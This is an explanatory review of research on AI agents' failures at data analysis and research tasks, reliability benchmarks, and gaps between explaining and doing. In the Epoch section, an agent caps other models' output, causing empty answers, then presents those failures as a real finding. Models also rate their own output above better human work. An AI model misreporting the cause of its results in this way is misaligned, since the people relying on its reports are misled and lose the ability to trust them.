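Errors in carrying out plans seem less revealing. In a set of cancer records, an agent searched for the letters "MALE" to find male patients, but the search also matched "FEMALE", so it recorded the wrong sex for some patients. The model could surely tell men from women, but the agent wrote a bad search pattern and didn't check the results closely enough. On questions about patents, where dates come in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019", every agent relied on search patterns that missed some of the forms, and none ever answered correctly.

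The exact percentages are uncertain. A researcher who checked 30 of GPT-5's classifications fully agreed with 20. GPT-5.4, which classified the same runs, attributed 42% of the failures to bad plans and 44% to faulty execution. But both models attributed few of the failures to choosing the wrong data (11% and 13%).

This differs from *GDP.xlsx*, where all four failures that the researchers examined involved missing evidence. One reason is that a database is easier to search than a workbook. An agent can list a database's tables and columns with a command, whereas a spreadsheet may have important information in a comment, a color or a picture. Ma and colleagues also gave their agents a description of every database and hints about what was wrong with the data, but accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points when they took this help away.

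The tests also differ in which part of the work they make hard. Ma and colleagues deliberately damaged their data, so an agent that had found the right table still had to clean it. Many requests in *GDP.xlsx* are easy once the agent has found the right cells. Unsurprisingly, agents mostly failed at whatever the researchers had made hard.

Part of the disagreement is about how to label errors. A search pattern that misses half of the date formats, for example, drops records that belong in the answer. Ma and colleagues count this as faulty execution, but Garre and colleagues would probably call it an incomplete search. In both tests, agents tended to accept a partial result without checking what they had left out.

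For one set of questions about US government spending, Ma and colleagues corrupted the award numbers that link the tables, for instance by replacing some zeros with the letter O. When given hints that pointed out the problem, Gemini made an average of 48.9 tool calls per attempt, many of them to deal with the damage. Without the hints, it averaged 22.7 calls, never discovered the problem and gave wrong answers.

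Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026), in *Data Analysis in the Wild*, provide some further support for the findings of *GDP.xlsx*. They tested models on public government data, with tables averaging about 210,000 rows. They found that current agents fell short in retrieving facts accurately from complex tables and in drawing findings together into a coherent account.

### Staff work at Epoch AI and research tasks at OpenAI

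Office analysis also includes work for which nobody can write an answer key in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to human work. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

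The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

The agent failed to connect the limit it had set with the empty answers it got, which makes this one of the better examples of missing understanding in these tests. Careless search can't explain the mistake, because the agent had chosen the limit itself and had the results in front of it. The bad setting was a lesser problem, since researchers often run a small experiment to discover such things. People make this kind of mistake too, but an experienced researcher who saw that many empty answers would suspect the setup first.

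In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched the level of a contractor in analysing a data center. The models often relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to review its own report is a weak safeguard.

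OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how agents performed on work that the company's researchers actually hand over to them. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for signs of trouble, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

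These figures are estimates by a company that sells agents. Researchers presumably also give agents tasks they think agents can do, so the success rate across all their work may be lower. The gap between 79% and 25% is still too large to dismiss. But code that serves a model to users has to run fast and work with a lot of other software, which probably gives an agent many more chances to make a fatal mistake. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agents understand one kind of work and not the other.

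### When checking takes less time than doing the work

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be useful if its answers are quick to check. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to answer a question about a workbook, and an agent's answer is right 38.3% of the time. If she can check the answer in 10 minutes and does the work herself whenever it is wrong, she spends an average of 47 minutes per question and saves 13. If checking takes 30 minutes, she spends an average of 67 minutes, which is longer than she would need without the agent.

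Using an agent saves time if checking its work takes less than p × t, where p is the agent's probability of success and t is the time the job would take a person. For a three-hour job, a success rate of 25% leaves up to 45 minutes for checking, and a rate of 79% leaves more than two hours. This calculation treats a failed answer as worthless, which is usually too pessimistic. When 90% of the cells in a financial model are correct, an analyst can keep them if she can find the mistake that spoiled the others. Hong and colleagues think that Epoch's failed drafts can help, but only if a person finds and fixes each error.

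How long checking takes depends on the kind of mistake. In Uniyal and colleagues' test, the most common failure was that the requested chart or formula was missing, which a user can see at a glance whatever the agent claims. A researcher can also quickly confirm three codes by looking them up in a clinical dictionary. But to find out whether the agent missed any, she has to search the whole dictionary, which is the job she gave the agent. If an agent's only mistakes are omissions, it may therefore save her little time when she needs a complete list, but a lot when she needs only one code to start from.

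Epoch now uses AI for some of its basic chart-making, where the results are easy to check. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. An employee who knows the data can usually spot a bad chart by looking at it.

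## Failures on easy questions and gaps between explaining and doing

In November 2026, a research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) showed that models from more than one company miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture. People who doubt that language models understand anything often cite mismatches like this, as well as cases in which a model explains something correctly but does it wrong, or the reverse.

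If a person failed easy questions, or showed a gap between explaining a task and doing it, we would wonder what she really knew. To doubt a model's knowledge for the same reason, we have to assume that its failures have the causes they would have in a person.

### The jagged frontier

In a 2023 field experiment on how AI affects the speed and quality of office work, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" between what AI can and can't do. The frontier is jagged because a model may do one task well and fail another that looks equally hard to people.

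Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who worked on that experiment, thinks the gaps have since changed. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first website it made was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it didn't find any of them on its own.

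Models still make simple errors, though. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions designed to be trivially easy for people. All eight got the same ten questions right every time, and none ever got three others right. Nobody gave the questions to a group of people under the same conditions, so we don't know how easy they are, but Kelly and colleagues did test people in their study.

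### How Humanity's First Exam measures reliability

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has one original question, called the seed, and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to 18 models six times, without tools.

They report two measures for each prompt. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. If c of the six attempts were right, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the formulas are:

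```text
pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)
pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)
```

Suppose a model gets a task right in five of six attempts. Any four of those attempts include a right one, so pass@4 is 1. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from the six, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

The family score multiplies the pass^4 values of the four prompts, which gives the chance that 16 attempts, four per prompt, are all correct. A single mistake can lower the score sharply. A model that is right every time on three prompts and five times out of six on the fourth has answered 23 of 24 attempts correctly (96%), but its family score is only 0.33.

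The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Their family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five solved at least one prompt in every family, so Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability. That conclusion is slightly too generous, because a model gets full credit on this measure even if it can solve only one of the four versions. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 on single prompts was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so its few failures were mostly on prompts it got wrong nearly every time.

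People scored 90.8% on the seeds, working with pen and paper and typically taking about a minute per question. The 12 best models all scored higher on a single attempt, even though the selection of questions favored people. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one of five older models failed it. On all 315 candidate seeds, people scored 80.3%.

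Nobody measured how often a person gets all 16 attempts right. If a person had a 90.8% chance on each attempt and her mistakes were independent, she would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. Her real score would probably be higher, since people also tend to miss the same questions repeatedly. But people would still fall short of 100%, so a family score below 100% can't by itself show that a model doesn't understand.

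### Sorting, symbols and arithmetic

The skills in the exam that most resemble work with tables are sorting a list, manipulating symbols by rule and doing simple arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues don't report separate scores for these skills, only one figure for a group of 40 families, most of them text only, that also includes tasks such as reversing strings and obeying strict formatting rules.

The table below shows the share of families in which all 16 attempts would be right. The models ran at their highest reasoning effort, except in the low-effort column.

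| Model | All categories | Symbols and arithmetic | Symbols and arithmetic, low effort | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 98.3% | 57.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% | 97.5% | 55.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 83.3% | 77.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.6% | 30.0% | 13.2% | 21.3% |

The best models are very reliable at these tasks if they can reason first. With little reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 attempts right in only 57% of the families. Across the 18 models, more reasoning raised the family score by an average of 26 points for symbol manipulation, 22 for sorting and 20 for arithmetic, but only 2 for counting objects in pictures.

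A model that sorts a list correctly after some reasoning must have a method for sorting, so its mistakes without reasoning don't show that it lacks one. Similarly, a bookkeeper who adds a column wrongly in her head but correctly on paper knows how to add. For someone who uses a model on tables, the reasoning effort setting may therefore matter more than the choice between two leading models.

Smaller models made another kind of mistake. Kelly and colleagues attributed 132 failures to slips in carrying out simple text procedures, and 111 of these came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

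### Errors of sight and errors of understanding

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam. The most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. A language model assigned these causes, but a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to visual errors.

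If a model misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 and then adds the column correctly, its mistake is in reading the page, not in addition. Most tables reach a model as text, so image-reading errors can't affect them. Such errors can affect a scanned invoice, a screenshot or a chart, and some of the workbooks in the *GDP.xlsx* tests held essential facts in pasted diagrams. An office that gets wrong totals from scanned invoices can type out a few and ask again. If the typed versions come out right, the model needs a better image reader but probably understands invoices well enough.

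Visual errors are arguably more relevant to meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, because a model that can't tell which mugs are steaming has a weak link between the word "steam" and steam itself. But a model that counts three steaming mugs when there are four has still found most of them, so it has some link, though a faulty one.

The pattern of failures within families also helps to identify their cause. Failing one version of a question was only weak evidence that a model would fail the others, whereas a model that didn't know how to count should fail all four versions of a counting question. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% it would have had if its failures on the four versions were unrelated. In most families where one of the 12 best models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one version. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one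 family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong attempts.

This is evidence against the idea that the models lack the concept, but not against the strong parrot hypothesis, which predicts sensitivity to surface details. The clearest sign of parroting is giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after someone has changed its crucial condition. Kelly and colleagues found that models did this, or accepted a false premise, in 8% of wrong answers. That is less than 1% of all attempts, though many of the questions had no familiar version whose answer a model could repeat.

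People also get easy questions wrong. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Three of four also missed or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of a gap between explaining and doing. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

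Mancoridis and colleagues base their argument on how exams work. Teachers can't test every use of a concept, so they ask a few questions and infer the rest. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of consistent ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get the definition and every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, so it could answer every keystone question correctly without understanding the concept. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of legend.

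They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked only at concepts that a model had defined correctly, and measured how often it failed to use them:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
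| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate, so that guessing yes or no, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. Results also varied widely between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the production tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

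Definitions are among the most copied sentences on the internet, so the strong parrot hypothesis predicts this combination of good definitions and poor use. It less easily explains why the models still produced suitable examples 60% of the time, under conditions the researchers set for each concept.

The argument depends most on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can use it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers tested no people. Many bookkeeping students, for example, can define an accrual and still record one in the wrong month. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They added correct uses to the keystone, so a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly before they tested it further,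 but its later performance improved only modestly. The LessWrong essay also halves all three failure rates, although only the first had been doubled.

That reply makes it harder to blame the choice of keystone, but it doesn't show how people would have done on the same tasks, some of which were difficult. To judge psychological biases, for instance, models had to agree with behavioral scientists about posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The study is good evidence that a model's definition of a concept is a poor guide to how well it will use the concept, but weaker evidence that no person would show the same gap.

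### Whether newer models still contradict themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. They asked a model to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance, the models averaged 0.78. GPT-4o scored 0.36, and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.97.

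Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar checks on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but did not repeat the test of definitions and uses. On the same scale, agreement averaged 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones. The mean of the two is again 0.78, which suggests little progress in a year, though the concepts were different and some of the ten models were older. In another check, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to answer the new version. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, close to chance.

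However, self-consistency is a poor test of correctness. Someone who thinks a haiku has an eight-syllable line could give the same wrong answer every time. On medical cases, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of the errors that doctors had identified.

Other work from 2026 on newer models and agents suggests that the gap often lies between reaching a conclusion and acting on it:

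- *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares a model's judgment that it needs a tool with whether it then calls one. In one version of Qwen3, cases of knowing without acting exceeded the reverse by 42.6 points. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 2.0 points.
- *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that on cancer treatment decisions, models had the relevant knowledge but failed to commit to a decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. They often listed the correct treatment and then asked for more information, typically when the guidelines allowed several.
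- *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes models whose written reasoning noted what was wrong with a falsified definition, but which accepted it anyway. Every model missed 69 of the falsified definitions. Most of these had lost a part, and the researchers think people would also find such omissions hard to notice.

A model can fail to use information it has, even when it writes nothing down. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports on a small Qwen model that had to spot hazards in medical cases. A probe of its internal activity ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The two figures measure different things, so the 53-point gap the researchers report isn't exact. Still, the model clearly didn't miss those hazards just because it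 lacked the information.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version of the problem, a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model states the correct algorithm and then fails to carry it out. A simple remedy is to have an interpreter run the algorithm as code. The shop's agent does this, so the owner may never see the gap's effects in her totals.

### Compilers and neural networks

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found mismatches between explanation and action in both directions. The two experiments, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5, ran for ten rounds at a time. In each round, the model looked at measurements of a system, hypothesized what was limiting it, chose a change and saw the result. Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if performance improved, and an explanation as correct if the measurement it named changed as predicted.

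In the first experiment, the model's task was to speed up ten small benchmark programs by choosing from 12 hints to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. Its actions succeeded 72% of the time, but its explanations were right only 41% of the time. For one program, its explanation was that the change would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed.

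In the second, the model adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network, choosing from 24 possible changes. Its explanations were right 90% of the time, but its actions succeeded 60% of the time. In one round, it correctly blamed a new training method for making the network unstable. It then chose a standard remedy, but the network's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Performance was 31 points higher on actions than on explanations in one experiment, and 30 points lower in the other. The difference between these gaps is 61 points, with a 95% interval from 33 to 91, so the two experiments probably do differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The compiler results come from more than 4,000 runs of only ten programs, and the second experiment used one network and one set of images. Chacón Sartori accepts that two domains can show only that such a reversal is possible.

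Even the individual rates are hard to rely on. The best speedup in the cache example was 1.3%, so a "success" could be tiny. In a separate compiler test of how many past rounds the model should see, the best average success rate was 33%. If the model's explanations had still been right 41% of the time, its actions would no longer have succeeded more often than its explanations were right. Chacón Sartori also estimates that the rates for explanations could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points, because an explanation can be right about something that nobody measured.

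The explanations in the two experiments also differed in difficulty, because a network's training program shows directly that the error is rising, while a processor's counters give only indirect signs of what is happening inside it. People have also published advice on compiler hints for decades, so the model could choose a good one without working out why it would help. Choosing a hint this way fits the parrot description fairly well, but so does a mechanic who knows that tightening a certain bolt stops a certain rattle without knowing why.

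Chacón Sartori sets a stricter standard, under which an agent understands only if it acts well because its explanation is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku would fail this test, because it said it carried the 1 when carrying played no part in its one-step addition. Many people would fail it too. Chacón Sartori cites a 1977 finding by psychologists that healthy people confidently give false reasons for their own choices.

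### When an error pattern differs in kind

A doctor may diagnose a disease she can't treat, but she knows this and refers the patient to somebody else. Chacón Sartori thinks language models lack this awareness and recommend treatments with the same confidence whether or not the treatments are likely to work. Similarly, *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) notes that a person who can't think of a word usually knows she would recognise it, and can describe it in the meantime. Models in the same position rarely pause, describe the word or hedge.

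The models in the cancer study held back too often, so the difference isn't absolute. On Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But nobody checked how often the models hedged when they were right, so we can't tell whether hedging was a useful sign of a wrong answer.

Across 19 kinds of question on the exam, the ones that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. This shows that models work differently from people, but not whether they understand the questions. A pocket calculator also has different strengths from a person, since it can do long division but can't read handwriting. A color-blind accountant will miss red cells in a workbook that her colleagues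 spot at once, but that doesn't mean she doesn't understand accounts.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates errors that people typically avoid from errors that resemble human biases, and outright failure from success that disappears after small changes. Only some combinations of these count strongly against understanding. The strongest evidence would be a mistake that people avoid, that the model makes even after reading the text correctly and reasoning further, and that follows the usual wording in every variant. An example would be a model that kept treating "paid" as settled after the owner left a note to the contrary, however the owner phrased it.

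Inconsistent mistakes are harder to interpret than consistent ones. A bookkeeper who believes that cancelled orders count as debts will include them every month, and the owner can correct her with one sentence. A model that leaves them out in March and includes them in April has no stable false belief to correct. Its mistake is more like a slip than a misconception, but the inconsistency also means that the owner can infer little about next month's work from one correct month or one correct definition of a debt.

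## How to weigh successes against failures

Suppose a model correctly leaves cancelled orders out of a shop's debts in March but includes them in April. Someone who thinks the model understands debts can excuse the April error as a slip, and someone who calls it a parrot can dismiss the March success as luck or memory. If both can explain away any result they like, neither will ever have to change their mind. They need a rule for when such an explanation is acceptable, and a way to judge the two results together.

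### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of a language, from performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks competence in that language.

Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines should observe this distinction, as psychologists do with babies and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When they watched puppet shows, which require no grip, they stared longer at objects that floated in the air, so poor hand control was a good excuse for dropping toys. Chimpanzees that grow up among English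 speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract did not excuse the failure.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't refer to human knowledge. They complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a success came from a trick, but seldom ask whether a failure came from an obstacle unrelated to the ability they wanted to test.

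One such obstacle is the form of the question. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to answer 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The comparison often gave better results, so some models were evidently sensitive to the grammar but bad at answering questions about it. Another obstacle is lack of room to work, as when a model must answer without writing out any steps. A third is interference from memorised answers, which kept spoiling the results of the small model that learned addition on a 113-hour clock, even after the general method was in place.

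### When an excuse is legitimate

Millière and Rathkopf's test is whether the cause of a failure lies among the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. If it lies elsewhere, the failure says little about the ability. Since we can rarely look inside a model, the practical version is to remove the supposed obstacle, leave the rest of the task as it was, and try again. The same approach works for excuses about successes:

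| Excuse | Test | The excuse holds if |
|---|---|---|
| It misread the scanned page | Type out the figures | The typed version comes out right |
| The file was too long to keep track of | Supply only the relevant rows | The short version comes out right |
| The wording misled it | Ask in several other ways | Most of the other wordings work |
| It had no room to work | Let it write out its steps | The steps lead to the right answer |
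| It succeeded because it had seen the answer | Change the names and amounts | The success disappears |
| It succeeded by a shortcut | Add a case where shortcut and rule disagree | It gives the shortcut's answer |

A tester who removes an obstacle for the model must not also do the work being tested. Supplying only the relevant rows is fair if the question is whether the model can add up debts, but unfair if the question is whether it can find them. Similarly, if the tester tells the model to leave out cancelled orders, the result doesn't show whether it knows what a debt is.

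When a model fails a task, people can disagree about which part of the task caused the failure. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver must change another string in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting along the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. That reply is legitimate only if the models solve the scrambled puzzles when something else does the counting.

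Comparisons with people often put language models at a disadvantage that is easy to miss. In one experiment, people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Some failures can't be excused by obstacles unrelated to ability. Firestone describes nine older image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when they had to classify two shapes as the same or different. Blurry vision did not explain the failure, the networks had the same two answers to choose from as people did, and they learned other relations between shapes easily. Firestone concluded that the difference between the networks and people was probably deep. A defender who kept inventing obstacles after such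 a result would make the same mistake as a critic who calls every success a trick, because neither would accept any result as evidence against their view.

A model's success shouldn't be dismissed just because its method differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf would credit a model with competence at addition even if its procedure were unfamiliar, as long as it worked across the whole range.

### Comparing three hypotheses

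If some successes and failures remain after this sorting, we can ask how strongly each explanation led us to expect both. Consider a model's record on order lists. The model may rely on surface statistics, it may represent debts partially and use that representation unreliably, or it may understand debts robustly. Suppose it has succeeded on fresh lists but has been inconsistent on easy variants, getting some rewordings right and others wrong.

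The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show the method. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third. Multiplying the two chances, as if the successes and failures were independent once we know which hypothesis is true, gives the weight of that hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Chance of the successes | Chance of the failures | Weight | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
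| Surface statistics | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 7.5% |
| Partial representation, used unreliably | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.4900 | 77.5% |
| Robust understanding | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0950 | 15.0% |

The last column shows each weight divided by 0.6325, the sum of all three. Surface statistics explain the failures best, and robust understanding explains the successes best, but each makes the other set of results surprising. Partial representation does better than either because it makes neither the successes nor the failures surprising.

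Even a sceptic who begins with 80% on surface statistics and 10% on each of the other hypotheses ends up favouring partial representation, with 51% on it and 39% on surface statistics.

Contamination matters more. If the model had seen the lists with their answers, it would probably have succeeded whatever its method. If that chance is 0.95 under all three hypotheses, the successes no longer favor any of them. Only the failures then affect the probabilities, which become 54% for surface statistics, 40% for partial representation and 6% for robust understanding. Even a 50% chance of contamination raises the probability of surface statistics from 7.5% to 41%. A few tasks that are certainly new can therefore be better evidence than a thousand that the model may have seen.

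The method also exposes a weakness in the winning hypothesis. "Partial and unreliable" fits nearly any mix of results unless its defender specifies where the model should fail. A useful version might predict, for example, that most mistakes on order lists will disappear when the model writes out its steps, but that mistakes about cancelled orders will remain.

Some readings of the parrot claim can't be tested by weighing successes against failures. Zimmerman and colleagues remark that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, nearly everything in their experiment is pattern matching, including the exact translations. "It only matches patterns" is then equally true under all three hypotheses, so the calculation doesn't make it more or less probable, and a critic who reads the claim this way can't cite miscounted coffee mugs as evidence for it.

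### Failures and successes that somebody selected

The calculation assumed that nobody chose the evidence for its outcome, but people usually do. Humanity's First Exam and *GDP.xlsx* both started from failures by earlier models. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their exam isn't a uniform sample of everyday queries. The selection is less of a problem for 16 of the 18 models they tested, because those came out after the questions were written. Demonstrations have the opposite bias, because a company that tries a hundred tasks will show the ones that worked.

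With the invented numbers, a tester who tries 50 independent sets of easy variants on a model with robust understanding has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one inconsistent failure. A company that tries 100 fresh tasks on a model that relies on surface statistics has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If we hear only about that failure and that success, the probability we give each hypothesis should stay near one third.

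Selecting successes weakens the evidence less when the wrong method would be extremely unlikely to produce them. If surface statistics would produce a valid proof once in a trillion attempts, the chance of getting one in a thousand attempts is still only about one in a billion. A demonstration of very hard new work can therefore be strong evidence that an ability exists, even if somebody selected it from many attempts.

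A base rate is the share of ordinary requests that a system gets right. Filtered failures and chosen successes don't provide one. To estimate it, a user has to choose the tasks before seeing how the system does on them. If the shop's owner picks 60 past requests at random and the agent gets all of them right, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such requests is below 5%. A single mistake would weaken that conclusion.

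### A hundred steps in a row

Successes and failures are harder to weigh on long tasks, because small chances of error at each step add up. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and errors are never corrected, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. Succeeding half the time would require 99.3% per step, and succeeding 99% of the time would require 99.99%.

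Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task, H, that a model can finish with a chosen probability s:

```text
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has even odds of completing about 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same odds.

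On long tasks, a success should count for more than a failure. A model that gets 99% of steps right fails a 100-step task 63% of the time, and one that gets 95% right fails it 99% of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence of which model is being tested. A single success is much stronger evidence, because it is about 62 times as likely from the better model.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions behind the formula. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, later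 answers got worse, whereas people usually improve at a task with practice. The planted mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. GPT-5, now an old model, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

A model's accuracy on a step can also depend on how much other work the task includes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two open reasoning models. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. A model that gets a step wrong in a long task may therefore be able to do that step correctly in a short one.

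Data on whole tasks can't easily show whether errors become rarer or more common as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance probably falls. Zhao replies that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same decline. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and half carry 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5%, but after 30 minutes most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among those still going is about 1.5%, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed.

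### Noticing and repairing errors

A model can also reach even odds of completing a 100-step task by repairing its errors. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has to notice and fix about 31% of its mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models without outside feedback don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves, and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors, while a much more accurate model fixed only 16.7%, probably because its remaining errors were harder to spot. Outside feedback, such as a failed test or an error message, makes repair easier.

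Repeating a step and taking the majority answer helps only if the model is usually right. If a model gets a step right 60% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, a majority vote over 101 independent tries is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 2% of the time. *LEAD* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck, where one step that a model consistently gets wrong makes success on a long task practically impossible, even if the model is highly competent at all the others. Such a failure is good evidence that the model has a gap at that step, but it reveals little about how well the model handles the other steps.

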